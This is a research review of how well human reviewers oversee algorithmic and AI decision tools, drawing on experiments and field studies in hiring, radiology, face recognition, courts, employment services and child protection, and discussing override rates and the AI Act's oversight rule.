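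One group of professionals decided alone. A second group saw grades from a "generic" AI, which the researchers had trained on data that included gender and nationality. This AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third group saw grades from a "fair" AI trained without gender or nationality. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

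Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans, while those who used the generic AI favoured men and Germans. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender bias but were still biased by nationality. The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

The AI had only a weak influence on each choice. Even when its grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. This influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias across the whole group. The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with an AI as without one.

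EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that organisations should move from relying on individual overseers to an integrated system with clear guidelines and continuous monitoring of outcomes. The experiment supports the criticism of relying on individual overseers, but it did not test the integrated system. The experiment was also artificial, because the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant and "hired" people to add up numbers.

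### Mistakes that look normal

Reviewers may also change a great deal without correcting the worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 students, such as the family's economic status and the student's favourite subject, along with a recommended prediction. One group of 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 participants could change it.

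Participants changed the recommendation 63 percent of the time and made the predictions slightly worse. Their answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the group that could change nothing. They changed the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 points, less often than the rest (60 percent compared with 64 percent). When they did change one of the worst, they also moved it less, by 9.6 points compared with 11.3.

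Participants chose whether to take advice from an algorithm or from another person, and the researchers made the two sets of advice almost identical. They intervened equally often on both but made smaller changes to the algorithm's advice, which is a mild form of automation bias. The failure on large errors was the same for both sources.

The participants changed most of the predictions they saw, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. A more likely explanation is that a prediction based on nine facts goes badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than others with the same background. The participants had only those nine facts, which would not identify such a student. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

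The power to make changes also raised the share of choices in favour of the algorithm from 66 to 73 percent, and participants felt more confident in their predictions, although these were less accurate. This gives some support to Green's claim that human oversight makes people more willing to adopt a system without making it safer. However, the loss of accuracy was small, and people who know American schools might have done better.

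Face recognition raises a similar difficulty, because the errors that remain in a well-tuned system are the ones that look most like correct answers. The software scores the similarity of two photographs and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false matches, in which the software matches photographs of two different people. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can catch the remaining false matches.

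The researchers ran four commercial face recognition algorithms on about nine million pairs of photographs. For each algorithm, they selected the pairs of different people it had scored as most alike within three bands of strictness. The false match rate was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 in the loosest band, and between one in 100,000 and one in a million in the strictest. Then 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces each judged twelve pairs, nine showing different people and three showing the same person.

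The volunteers missed 8.5 percent of the false matches in the loosest band and 21 percent in the strictest. According to the paper's discussion, detection dropped by more than half, but in its results the misses more than doubled while detection fell from about 91 percent to 79 percent. The volunteers' sensitivity, d', fell from 1.81 to 1.24. These are good results for untrained people, since the researchers had picked the hardest pairs in each band.

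A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer errors overall. In a million comparisons of different people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5 percent of them would let 85 through. A rate of one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers who miss 21 percent would let about two through. But an agency that tightens the threshold should expect its reviewers to miss a larger share of the false matches that remain.

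The volunteers also rejected many correct matches, recognising only 67 percent of the pairs that showed the same person. Reviewers who did this at a border would delay many legitimate travellers. The error rate may be lower in practice, because the researchers chose the true matches with the lowest scores, and because volunteers who saw mostly different people may have become too ready to answer "different".

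Algorithms of similar accuracy also differed in how easily people caught their mistakes. In the strictest band, d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across algorithms. Each algorithm had only three false matches per band, so one or two unusual pairs could explain much of this difference. Still, a buyer who plans to rely on human review has good reason to test for it.

The volunteers never saw the algorithm's result, so the experiment measures how well people compare faces without automation bias. Reviewers who know that the software has reported a match may do worse.

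### Good advice, badly combined

Radiologists have the expertise that the Zurich students lacked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. "Accuracy" here means agreement with five senior chest specialists.

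In one experiment, an AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident radiologists less accurate. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve diagnoses.

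Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes in how radiologists revised their beliefs. The first is automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, in which people give the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and the AI's prediction should raise that to 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight raises the odds only to 3 to 1 (the square root of 9), or 75 percent.

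The other mistake is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it partly reflects what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose the radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, and the AI gives the same odds based on the same shadow. The odds should stay at 3 to 1 because the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who multiplies the two odds, as would be correct for independent evidence, gets 9 to 1 and becomes 90 percent certain instead of 75 percent.

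Automation neglect alone would do little damage, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction. In the paper's theoretical model, such a person is always better off with the AI than without it. Double counting is worse because it can lead a radiologist to order treatment that the evidence does not justify. The model that best fitted the data included both mistakes.

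Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose which patients. Most patients would do best with either a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or the AI alone, and few with a radiologist who sees it. This is a problem for rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act, which envisage a person looking at the system's output and deciding whether to accept it. But if radiologists avoided the two mistakes and combined the information correctly, many more patients would do best with a radiologist who uses AI. The experiment also used an image classifier published in 2019, and a newer system could change how cases should be divided.

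The radiologists improved when they received facts the AI lacked, whereas the Zurich participants, who had only the facts the algorithm had used, made its predictions worse. This suggests that a caseworker who can phone an employer adds more than one who rechecks the figures the software has already compared.

An older synthesis, published in 2024 by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, had similar results. It pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they tested much weaker systems than today's.

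### Explanations, practice and training

If reviewers can't tell when to trust a system, one remedy is to have it explain its outputs. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the professionals' screens showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. They could see that the generic AI added marks for being a man, but it still influenced them. Every group with an AI saw these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the professionals would have done worse without them.

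Other research suggests that explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies led by Bansal, Jacobs and Kim in which explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations. It also cites Turpin and colleagues, who found that a language model's account of its reasoning need not match how it reached its answer. Explanations that let people check an answer against the evidence have worked better, according to work by Fok and Weld and by Kim and colleagues. At the benefits agency, a link to the two identical payslips would be more useful than a statement that "income discrepancy" contributed 80 percent of the score.

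Practice without feedback seems to do little. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became faster as they got used to the software, but found no sign that their diagnoses improved. The participants in Zurich made 20 predictions without ever learning the right answers. People improved in some experiments that included feedback, such as the letter search by Becker and colleagues, although that experiment added extra targets along with the feedback. Several of the recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

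Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which novices compared unfamiliar faces more accurately after being told to concentrate on particular features, though the gains depend on the method of training. There is little evidence on whether training also makes people readier to contradict a machine. A general warning is probably not enough, since the professionals with the generic AI had received one. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a co-author of the Greek study, argues in Monash University's article that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a trial that will test whether "trained AI guidance" reduces teachers' grading errors, compared with untrained access to AI and with no AI.

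### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another idea is to have reviewers give their own judgement before the machine's answer can influence them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain, none of them recruited as legal professionals. Each read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants gave their judgement before they saw the AI's assessment, and the others did so afterwards.

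Of those who judged the third case before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 66 percent (49 of 74) judged it correctly, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen the assessment. Once the first group had seen the assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43 percent (32 of 74) gave the right answer. That was not significantly better than the other group's 34 percent at the same step.

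Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment. Many of the others chose "medium", which was neither the AI's answer nor the right one. These people would count as successful reviewers if success were measured by override rate.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence, and let people give their judgement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw it first. After everyone had seen the assessment, 31 percent of those who had judged first were right in all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30 percent of the others.

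Having people judge before they see the algorithm's advice has worked better in other experiments. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, people who judged first were less likely to accept wrong advice, though some still did.

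An agency that adopts this approach should therefore keep the first judgement on record. If a caseworker wrote "payments correct" and then confirmed a proposal to stop them, a supervisor could look at the case again. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion and another person or a committee settles disagreements, but they did not test it.

### AI help for the reviewer

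AI can also do part of the reviewer's searching. Worledge and colleagues tried this on default judgments, which courts give to creditors when the debtor does not respond. They first audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had ruled for the creditor. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 percent of the cases and awarded less money in 10 percent, and that 32 percent contained errors the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

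The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each of seven legal requirements, the assistant states whether the creditor's papers meet it and links to the passage or table that supports the answer. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant.

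Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, a relative gain of 6.0 percent. They also spent 12.8 fewer seconds on each requirement, a reduction of 25.9 percent.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
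| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such cases people working with an AI tended to do worse than the AI alone. Here, the students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, so the citations did not eliminate automation bias.

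The task probably helps explain the good result. The answer was somewhere in about 55 pages of documents, and checking a quoted date is quicker than finding it. Radiologists had no comparable way to check a probability. Much of the benefits agency's work resembles the court's, since whether one payslip duplicates another has a definite answer.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and the evidence that students caught more defects is weaker. With the assistant, they caught 94 percent of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 61 percent without it. They caught 82 percent of the most serious defects, those that should have ended the case, with the assistant and 73 percent without it. There were only 11 such defects, so that is a difference of one defect. The students were also reviewing creditors' paperwork, not a machine's decisions, and nobody has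 shown that the same help would work as well on the outputs of another AI system.

### Caseload, habit and consequences

None of these reviewers had a queue of files waiting. The Greek teachers checked one exercise each, and the law students had ten minutes for a case that court staff review in about four. Worledge and colleagues point out that a shorter limit might have hurt the unaided students most, in which case the experiment understates the assistant's value. But hurried reviewers might instead stop opening the citations and accept whatever the assistant recommends. A one-off experiment can't show which would happen, or how a caseworker's reviewing changes over a day of two hundred files.

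Participants also had no time to form habits. The AI's assessment was wrong in a third of Agudo and colleagues' cases, and the mark was wrong every time in the Greek experiment. When software errs only once in a hundred cases, its users learn over months that checking rarely finds a mistake. Agudo and colleagues cite Catalonia, where officials disagree with RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 percent of the time. That figure covers both correct and incorrect predictions, so it does not measure how many errors the officials miss, but it is much lower than the rate at which people in the laboratory rejected wrong advice. Experience could also help, as caseworkers may learn which employers tend to file twice.

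The consequences were small too. The Greek researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and the participants in Zurich earned a bonus of about six francs on average. No pupil failed and nobody lost an income as a result of the decisions. Real stakes might make reviewers more careful or, as the EDPS warns, more afraid to overrule the system. Employers also influence reviewers. The recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed had no manager to answer to in the experiment, but they saw their role as representing the company and said they would put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

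## Trials and natural experiments in working agencies

Studies of officials at work avoid the artificial conditions of the laboratory, but researchers cannot check each decision against a known right answer. They see only the outcome of the option the official chose, which is called the selective labels problem. An employment office that sends a woman on a training course learns whether she found a job afterwards, but not whether she would have found one without the course. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

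Using similar people who got the other option to estimate what would have happened can mislead. For example, a jailed man with a risk score of 5 might not have behaved like released men with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, explain that the judge may have jailed him because of something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo, that made him different from the men who went free.

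### How chance assignment helps

If chance decides which official handles a case, the officials' caseloads are alike on average, so differences in their results come from their choices. Researchers call the assignment "as-if random" when it comes from something like a booking system that ignores who the client is, rather than from an actual lottery.

Suppose each caseworker at an employment office sees 1,000 jobseekers and decides who should search for work alone and who needs a support programme. Caseworker D leaves 80 percent to search alone, and 60 percent of those find work within six months. Caseworker E leaves 90 percent to search alone, including some people D would have sent to a programme, and 58 percent of those find work in the same period. No caseworker leaves everyone to search alone, but if the trend continues in a straight line, an estimated 56 percent of the whole group would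 find work without programmes.

Suppose an algorithm would leave the 900 jobseekers with the best scores to search alone. A researcher repeats the calculation for only those 900 to find out how they would have done.

| | All 1,000: left alone | Of those, found work | Best-scoring 900: left alone | Of those, found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker D | 80% | 60% | 85% | 62% |
| Caseworker E | 90% | 58% | 95% | 60% |
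| Line extended to 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% | 59% |

Caseworker E and the algorithm would each leave 900 people without help. An estimated 59 percent of the algorithm's 900 would find work, compared with 58 percent of E's, so the algorithm is slightly better at picking people who can find work without help. The method assumes that the straight line holds up to 100 percent, and that caseworkers affect people's job prospects only through this decision.

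### Swedish caseworkers and their algorithm

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied this method to 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service made in 2022. Jobseekers booked remote meetings without knowing which caseworker they would get. An algorithm predicted whether each jobseeker would find work unaided within six months, and recommended either independent search or a programme. The caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it, and departed from the recommendation in 13.5 percent of cases. Some caseworkers left as many as 97 percent of their jobseekers to search alone, so Rambjer had to extrapolate only slightly.

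The jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone had an employment rate 1.3 percentage points lower than an equal share chosen by the algorithm's ranking would have had. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The gap measures how well caseworkers sorted people, not how many jobs were lost. Compared with the algorithm, caseworkers left alone more people who needed help and gave programme places to more people who would have found work without them.

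The algorithm was a weak benchmark. The agency put its accuracy at 68 percent, compared with 57 percent for classifying people at random. The agency had also made the ranking worse by adding cut-offs that steered programme places towards people who had been unemployed for longer. Measured against the algorithm's raw scores, the caseworkers did 2.2 points worse, and only about 5 percent of them did better.

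Rambjer estimated the effect on jobs separately, by comparing caseworkers who often departed from the recommendations with those who seldom did. Caseworkers who departed from them at an average rate reduced full-time employment after six months by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with those who always followed the algorithm. After twelve months the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. People on a programme have less time to look for work, so part of the early loss may be temporary. But most of the loss came from which people caseworkers sent to programmes, not how many they sent.

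The caseworkers did make access to programmes more equal. The algorithm recommended a programme to 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives, and Rambjer thinks this gap was wider than the two groups' job prospects justified. The caseworkers gave places to 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives, so they narrowed the gap mainly by sending more natives to programmes. Natives' employment after six months fell by about 1.6 points at the average rate of departures from the algorithm's recommendations, while Rambjer found no significant effect on immigrants. Whether this was fairer depends on how much the programmes help participants. Natives gained little from more equal access if the programmes mostly delayed their return to work.

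### A risk score for child-protection teams

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided much of the selective labels problem by using an outcome that hospitals record for every child, whether or not social workers visited the family. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and choose about 30 percent. A new tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the likelihood of entering foster care within two years. It drew mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

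The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The teams could look up the score for a random selection of families, while the screen showed no score for the rest. Families reported again stayed in the same group. Using the tool was optional, but the teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six components before the trial, but not the way they combined them. All six fell, though none reached the 5 percent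 threshold alone. The share of children with the worst records, the top 1 percent of the index, fell by 60 percent, but Grimon and Mills had not registered this analysis. The evidence that the tool protected children is good but not conclusive.

Teams with the score investigated different families, but not more families or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. In some support of this, the teams mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often in their notes when they had the score.

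The effects on disparities are much less certain. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others when teams worked without the tool. The estimated gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller with it, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in their use of a statistics program. The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Teams without it investigated Black children at a rate 20 points higher than the rate for other children, while teams with it investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

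The law ruled out a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, because some allegations require a visit whatever the family's history and others do not permit one. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated it. They took the control group and imagined investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores:

- Where the algorithm and the team would have made the same choice, they used the child's real outcome.
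- Where the team investigated a child whom the algorithm would have skipped, they assumed in the algorithm's favour that skipping the visit would have done no harm.
- Where the algorithm would have added a visit, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, and tried a range of values for it.

For realistic values, children did better under teams with the tool than under the simulated algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract contains the stronger claim that teams with the tool "would outperform" automation. Simulating whom the algorithm would investigate requires fewer assumptions and gives a clearer result. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided teams did, with no sign that this would have protected those children better.

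### Adding a tool and adding a reviewer

The findings of the Colorado trial and Rambjer's Swedish study can both be true in the same office, although the first seems to support human judgement and the second seems to undermine it. The trial compared people who had a tool with people who did not, while Rambjer compared people who had a tool with the tool's own choices. Suppose officials alone make 100 errors, software alone makes 60, and officials using the software make 70. Giving the officials the software removes 30 errors, but putting them in charge of it adds 10 compared with using the software alone.

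Evaluating rules such as Article 14 of the AI Act requires knowing what the overseer adds. The randomised part of the Colorado trial can't show this, because both groups had a team of social workers. Only the simulation bears on it, and its results on harm were inconclusive.

In an American court, Imai and colleagues randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The trial covered 1,891 cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but Grimon and Mills point out that only one judge took part. When the judge could see the score, decisions matched its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but the rate of mistakes was no different from when the judge could not see it.

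Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to compare the judge's unaided decisions with the score's recommendations. Following the score alone would have led to more mistakes, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who did not go on to reoffend. A court that had automated these decisions would therefore have had good reason to add this judge, even though the judge gained little from the score.

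Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed the method that Rambjer used. They had applied it to bail judges and found that overrides made decisions less accurate on average, though a minority of judges did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release defendants who faced charges of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The study included 62 judges, so this contrast is only suggestive.

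### Wrong scores and arbitrary scores

A software fault at a child-abuse hotline gave researchers a rare chance to see whether reviewers notice when a particular output is wrong, which none of the studies above shows. For some calls, the screening tool displayed a wrong risk score, as in an unannounced test with planted errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), this held even though an override required a supervisor's approval.

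This is the best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors in live work, because the staff did not know that anyone would check. It does not show that they caught most of the errors. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, and some of the wrong scores probably looked odd beside them. A plausible error might have got through, as the closest false matches did in the face recognition experiment.

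Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment on a different kind of flaw. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, so a person's score may depend on which model an organisation happened to choose. The researchers trained two models to predict admission to a selective American university, one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw only one model's score, chosen at random, so the experiment did not test how people respond when a system displays its uncertainty.

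Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 1.1 points, so the data are also consistent with the higher score improving an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

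Even if the true effect is zero, the officers may have weighed the score sensibly, or they may have ignored it, avoiding its errors but gaining nothing from it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every application came with a score.

### When the tool becomes routine

People may also use a score differently once it is no longer new. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia and found that judges relied on risk scores less over time. Both reviews of the court research describe this study.

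*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found a similar decline in another child-protection agency in the western United States. The agency's tool closely resembled the one in Colorado, but because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score only in morning meetings. Access to the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk families and to choose a less intrusive kind of investigation more often. These effects were small and faded over time.

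The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. Morning and afternoon teams received different kinds of reports. Records from before the launch do not show which meetings took place in the morning, so the researchers could not properly check whether morning and afternoon teams already differed. The results for low-risk families also vary with the method of analysis. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, although a finding of small, fading effects is hardly favourable to such tools.

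Wu's *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, reports a worse outcome. It uses national records from 2010 to 2023 to compare changes in counties that adopted screening tools with changes in other counties. After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15 percent. The number of investigations did not rise, and each took about a week longer. Wu argues that staff under time pressure start accepting the score by default and do less of their own analysis.

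Wu's explanation is possible, but none of these figures measures deference. Counties chose when to adopt a tool and may have changed other things at the same time. The confirmation rate also has a selective labels problem, because it exists only for families that someone investigated. It could fall because teams chose different families to investigate, or because investigators began to demand stronger evidence. The Colorado trial gives Wu's explanation little support, because teams there did not investigate high-scoring children more often and investigators found more injuries. Hospital records from Wu's counties would be a better test of whether children became less safe.

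### Why the results differ

These studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons, but reviewers also seem to have been more useful in some places than in others.

As in the radiology experiment, reviewers seem to do better when they have information the tool lacks. The Colorado teams knew that the score covered only a family's past and that they had to judge the new allegation themselves. Swedish caseworkers also had extra information, because they spoke to each jobseeker, and some used it well. When they overrode a recommendation for job-search assistance, they had to record a reason. Jobseekers left to search alone because they already had some work, or a job about to start, were 23.5 percentage points more likely to find full-time work than the average jobseeker. When the reason was only that the caseworker thought the jobseeker likely to find a job, the difference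 was 6.8 points.

Private information helps when it is specific and relevant, but reviewers also pick up facts that are neither, such as the out-of-state address. In another example, from work by Kleinberg and colleagues that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, judges tended to release high-risk defendants if the current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if it was serious. A computer model that copied the judges' usual decisions did better than they did, which suggests that much of what the judges added case by case was noise.

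Team discussion is a less convincing explanation. The Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, while Swedish caseworkers decided alone. But Grimon and Mills had no comparison group of social workers who decided alone, and they could not detect a greater reduction in harm in larger teams. The tool also made little difference at the agency Haim and Vaithianathan studied, which used teams too.

The time reviewers have might matter too. In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came from difficult cases, such as those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes or expressed uncertainty about in their notes. This does not show that longer discussions made the tool more useful, because teams naturally spend longer on difficult cases. None of these studies randomly varied how much time reviewers had, so neither this explanation nor Wu's argument about time pressure has been tested directly.

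Finally, officials may override a prediction because they are also pursuing a goal that the researcher doesn't measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Swedish caseworkers let 195 people search for work alone because they had declined a programme, and these people were 32 percentage points less likely than average to find full-time work. Those were bad overrides by Rambjer's measure, but the agency's rules require caseworkers to take jobseekers' preferences into account. In Virginia, judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores, and many people consider youth a reason for mercy even though it predicts reoffending.

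Not every override that worsened outcomes has such a defence. When the Virginia judges departed from the algorithm's advice, they also gave Black defendants longer sentences. Lee and colleagues cite research by Albright, which found that judges in Kentucky overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The Swedish caseworkers may have been trying to help the people who would benefit most from a programme, but their overrides reduced employment in the short run.

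A reason recorded at the time, before anyone knows the outcome, makes it easier to tell a deliberate trade-off from a mistake. The Swedish agency required caseworkers to give a reason only when they overrode a recommendation for job-search assistance, so it has reasons for about 3,200 of roughly 17,500 overrides.

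## Override records, observed meetings, appeals and court findings

The Swedish employment service has recorded reasons for some of its overrides. For three other European systems, the public record of human review is little more than one percentage per system.

### Officials who rarely disagree

VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's software for cases of men's violence against their partners or former partners. When a woman makes a complaint, a police officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software then puts her in one of five risk classes, which determines the police protection she gets. RisCanvi, in use in Catalan prisons since 2009, rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and staff consult it on matters such as parole. In 2014, Poland's job centres introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what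 help they could apply for.

The figures for VioGén come from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms. The figures for the other two systems come from *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* and *Poland*, both by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit.

| System | Outputs that staff changed | What staff could do | Where the figure comes from |
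|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | About 5% | Raise the risk class, never lower it | A 2014 study by Zurita Bayona |
| RisCanvi | 5% or less | Treat the result as guidance and settle on another risk level | An official's spoken estimate |
| Polish profiling | Just under 1% | Accept or refuse the profile | Early statistics |

An override rate doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch, so interpreting each of these figures also requires knowing what staff could do and why they acted as they did.

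The VioGén figure counts only cases in which officers raised a score, because they could not lower one. Officers also fill in the questionnaire themselves. One who believes a woman is in danger may mark a doubtful indicator as present, and the software's class will then match the officer's view without an override. This is a guess about how officers behave, but if it is right, the 5 percent figure underestimates their influence.

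The worrying interpretation is that officers hardly used the one power they had. In 2021 the software rated 87 percent of active cases in the two lowest classes, where a mistake leaves a woman with little protection. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score more as the pandemic increased their workload, though it gives no numbers. It warns, in conclusions reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that without clear instructions on when officers should intervene, two women in the same position may get different scores depending on who takes the complaint. Choosing between these interpretations would require knowing what happened to the women afterwards. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had released no comprehensive data on how well the system works and refused outside audits of the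 algorithm.

The Polish record is the most damaging of the three, because there is some evidence of why clerks agreed with the profile. They mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The labour ministry had meant the profile as advice but also wanted more uniform decisions, and these aims conflict. The clerks' reasons were mostly about their workplace. *How context matters* (2025), an article on welfare staff who oversee automated systems, points out that earlier research had concentrated on cognitive limitations.

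Clerks overrode the computer in 1 percent of cases, but they may not have deferred to it in all the others. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others the profile was one part of a broader assessment. Clerks also had to turn people's spoken answers into menu choices, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. If a clerk did this by picking a different menu option, the result would appear in the statistics as agreement.

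Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department told AlgorithmWatch that RisCanvi's validators, the staff who set the final risk level, agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is consistent with the 3.2 percent disagreement rate that Agudo and colleagues cite.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, checked the tool's predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 percent returned to prison for a new offence within five years. The tool had failed to flag 84 percent of those who returned, or about 24 percent of everyone released. If staff changed at most 5 percent of the results, they could have corrected only about a fifth of these misses, even if they never changed a correct one. The estimate is rough, because Camps was speaking of RisCanvi in general, not this group. An official report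 in 2014 also put the tool's sensitivity much higher, at 77 percent, counting both medium and high risk as a warning.

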